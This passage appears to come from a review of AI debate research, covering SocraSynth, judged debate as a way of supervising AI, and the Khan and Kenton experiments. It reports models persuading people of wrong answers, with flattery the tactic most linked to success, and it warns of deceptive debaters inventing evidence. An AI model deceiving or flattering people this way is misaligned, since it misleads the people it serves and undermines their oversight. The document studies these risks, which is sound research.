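Edward Chang's SocraSynth deals with excessive agreement by giving debaters opposing roles and setting how contentious they should be. Chang and Chang argue that a model tends by default to produce high-probability continuations, such as the majority view or the safest hedge. Asking it to attack that view changes the probabilities and can bring out coherent objections that it would rarely produce otherwise. The same argument casts doubt on voting, because five samples from one model may agree only by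 repeating the same high-probability mistake.

EVINCE, a later system, monitors the disagreement with measures from information theory. Suppose one debater gives a patient an 80% chance of having flu and a 20% chance of having COVID, while another says 30% and 70%. The total variation distance between them, the measure that Højer uses for rewritten prompts, is 0.5. If both later settle on 50% and 50%, the distance is zero. This shows that the debaters have converged, but not whether one produced a decisive test result or both simply compromised. Chang and Chang therefore want audits of the individual claims as well.

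Chang and Chang report no measurements of whether SocraSynth or EVINCE improves answers or the support for them. Du and colleagues found that prompts encouraging models to be more stubborn led to longer exchanges and better final answers, which is some indirect evidence that contentiousness helps. Pecher's prompts also required criticism, but no experiment compared them with gentler ones.

### Arguing before a judge

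Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed judged debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, so neither can end the argument by agreeing, and a person picks the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

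A debate can also reduce a huge question to one that a person can check. Suppose one debater gives a false total for 1,024 receipts, and the judge has time only to add up a few pairs of numbers and read one receipt. The opponent asks for the totals of the two halves. If these add up to the false total, at least one must be false, so the opponent picks a half with a false total and asks again. After ten rounds, the dispute is about a single receipt, which the judge can read.

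The opponent has to know which half is wrong, though. If an argument has thousands of steps and neither debater can find the flawed one, the honest debater can't show where the argument fails. Kenton and colleagues add that the theoretical guarantees apply only once training has made the debaters play as well as possible.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler kind of debate, in which the judge reads the whole transcript. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Only the debaters, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, could read the story. Each argued for one of two answers over three rounds, in up to 150 words per round. They could quote the story, and software marked the quotes that matched the text exactly.

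For comparison, judges also answered either with no help or with one adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time and took questions from the judge. The table shows how often judges picked the right answer.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who judged from a debate were nearly as accurate as people who had read the story (at least 89%). Accuracy was 94% when Khan and colleagues kept only the judgments that people were at least 75% confident in, which covered 65% of the questions. Letting people question the debaters made no difference.

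Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive. A model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and another model that hadn't read the story chose the most convincing one. A model judge reached the right answer more often after these debates. When they did the same for lone advisers, the judge became less accurate, because the advisers improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones.

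### Where the advantage shrinks

In the story experiment, the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and their quotes supplied some of it. Kenton and colleagues tested nine tasks, including maths, logic, science and questions about images, and on most of them the judge could see everything the debaters could. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were equally capable or weaker models.

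Kenton and colleagues found that debate led to better judgments than a lone adviser on every task. When the judge couldn't see the source text, debate also beat having no help, but judges did better still when they could read the text. On the other tasks, debate helped only slightly or not at all. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a lone adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. They also suspect that the judges' training had prepared them to answer questions rather than weigh debates.

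When advisers could choose which answer to defend, judges were as convinced by wrong answers as by right ones. Adding an opponent made judges slightly less likely to accept an adviser's right answer but much less likely to accept a wrong one. This is good evidence that opposition exposes some wrong answers, even when it adds little to overall accuracy.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use is closer to consulting a single adviser than to watching a debate. It mentions newer proofs of protection against dishonest systems, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues for debates and by Chen and colleagues for single advisers. Neither covers someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer, because both give the person a different role.

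*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can be bad at deciding whether to believe a model. People answered science, logic and probability questions, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they trusted models with a good record 67% of the time and models that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, models that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and models that had always been right 38% of the time. Arguing for the truth helped models persuade people only when those people were already confident in their own answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

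Those people had no opponent to point out the errors. The experiment also used questions that many people get wrong and didn't require the model to quote a source. It therefore doesn't count against debate, but it does show that questioning a model for a few minutes is a poor substitute for a debate.

### Better support or better persuasion

All these debate experiments score the judge's choice against an answer key, so a judge who picks the right side for a bad reason still counts as correct. In one of Jones and colleagues' transcripts, a human adviser uses mistaken reasoning to persuade the participant of the right answer, which would count as a success under this scoring.

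Another experiment by Khan and colleagues comes closer to separating support from persuasion. Model judges were most accurate when debaters could give only quotes, less accurate with quotes and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. The quotes supplied evidence, while the arguments made the wrong answer easier to defend. At least on these stories, much of the benefit of debate seems to come from having two debaters search the text for evidence for opposing answers. A lone adviser can leave out an inconvenient passage, but an opponent has a reason to find it. CRIT also asks a model to look for rival reasons, but gives it no incentive to find good ones.

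The false side may simply argue better. Khan and colleagues describe debaters' skill with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. A debater has one rating for defending right answers, $E_{\text{true}}$, and another for defending wrong ones, $E_{\text{false}}$. The judge picks the right answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{false}} - E_{\text{true}})/400}}$$

Suppose that defending the right answer is worth 100 rating points to a debater. If the two debaters are equally skilled, the judge will be right 64% of the time. If the debater defending the wrong answer is 200 points more skilled, the judge will be right only 36% of the time. Khan and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their main comparison by using two copies of the same model, but even then the right answer isn't always easier to defend. When people misjudged a debate, the most common reason was that the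 debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotes.

The models may also have made it easier for the correct answer to win. Models assigned a wrong answer often conceded, so Khan and colleagues chose tempting wrong answers and changed the prompts to make concessions less common. They warn that debate may work less well with models that are willing to deceive.

Without software to verify the quotes, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell. A genuine quote can still mislead out of context, but the opponent can then quote the next paragraph. Similarly, a debate about whether music lessons raise maths scores could reveal that the argument assumes that the lessons, not family background, caused the difference in scores. If one side then cites an experiment and the other says it doesn't exist, more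 debate won't help, and the judge will have to look it up.
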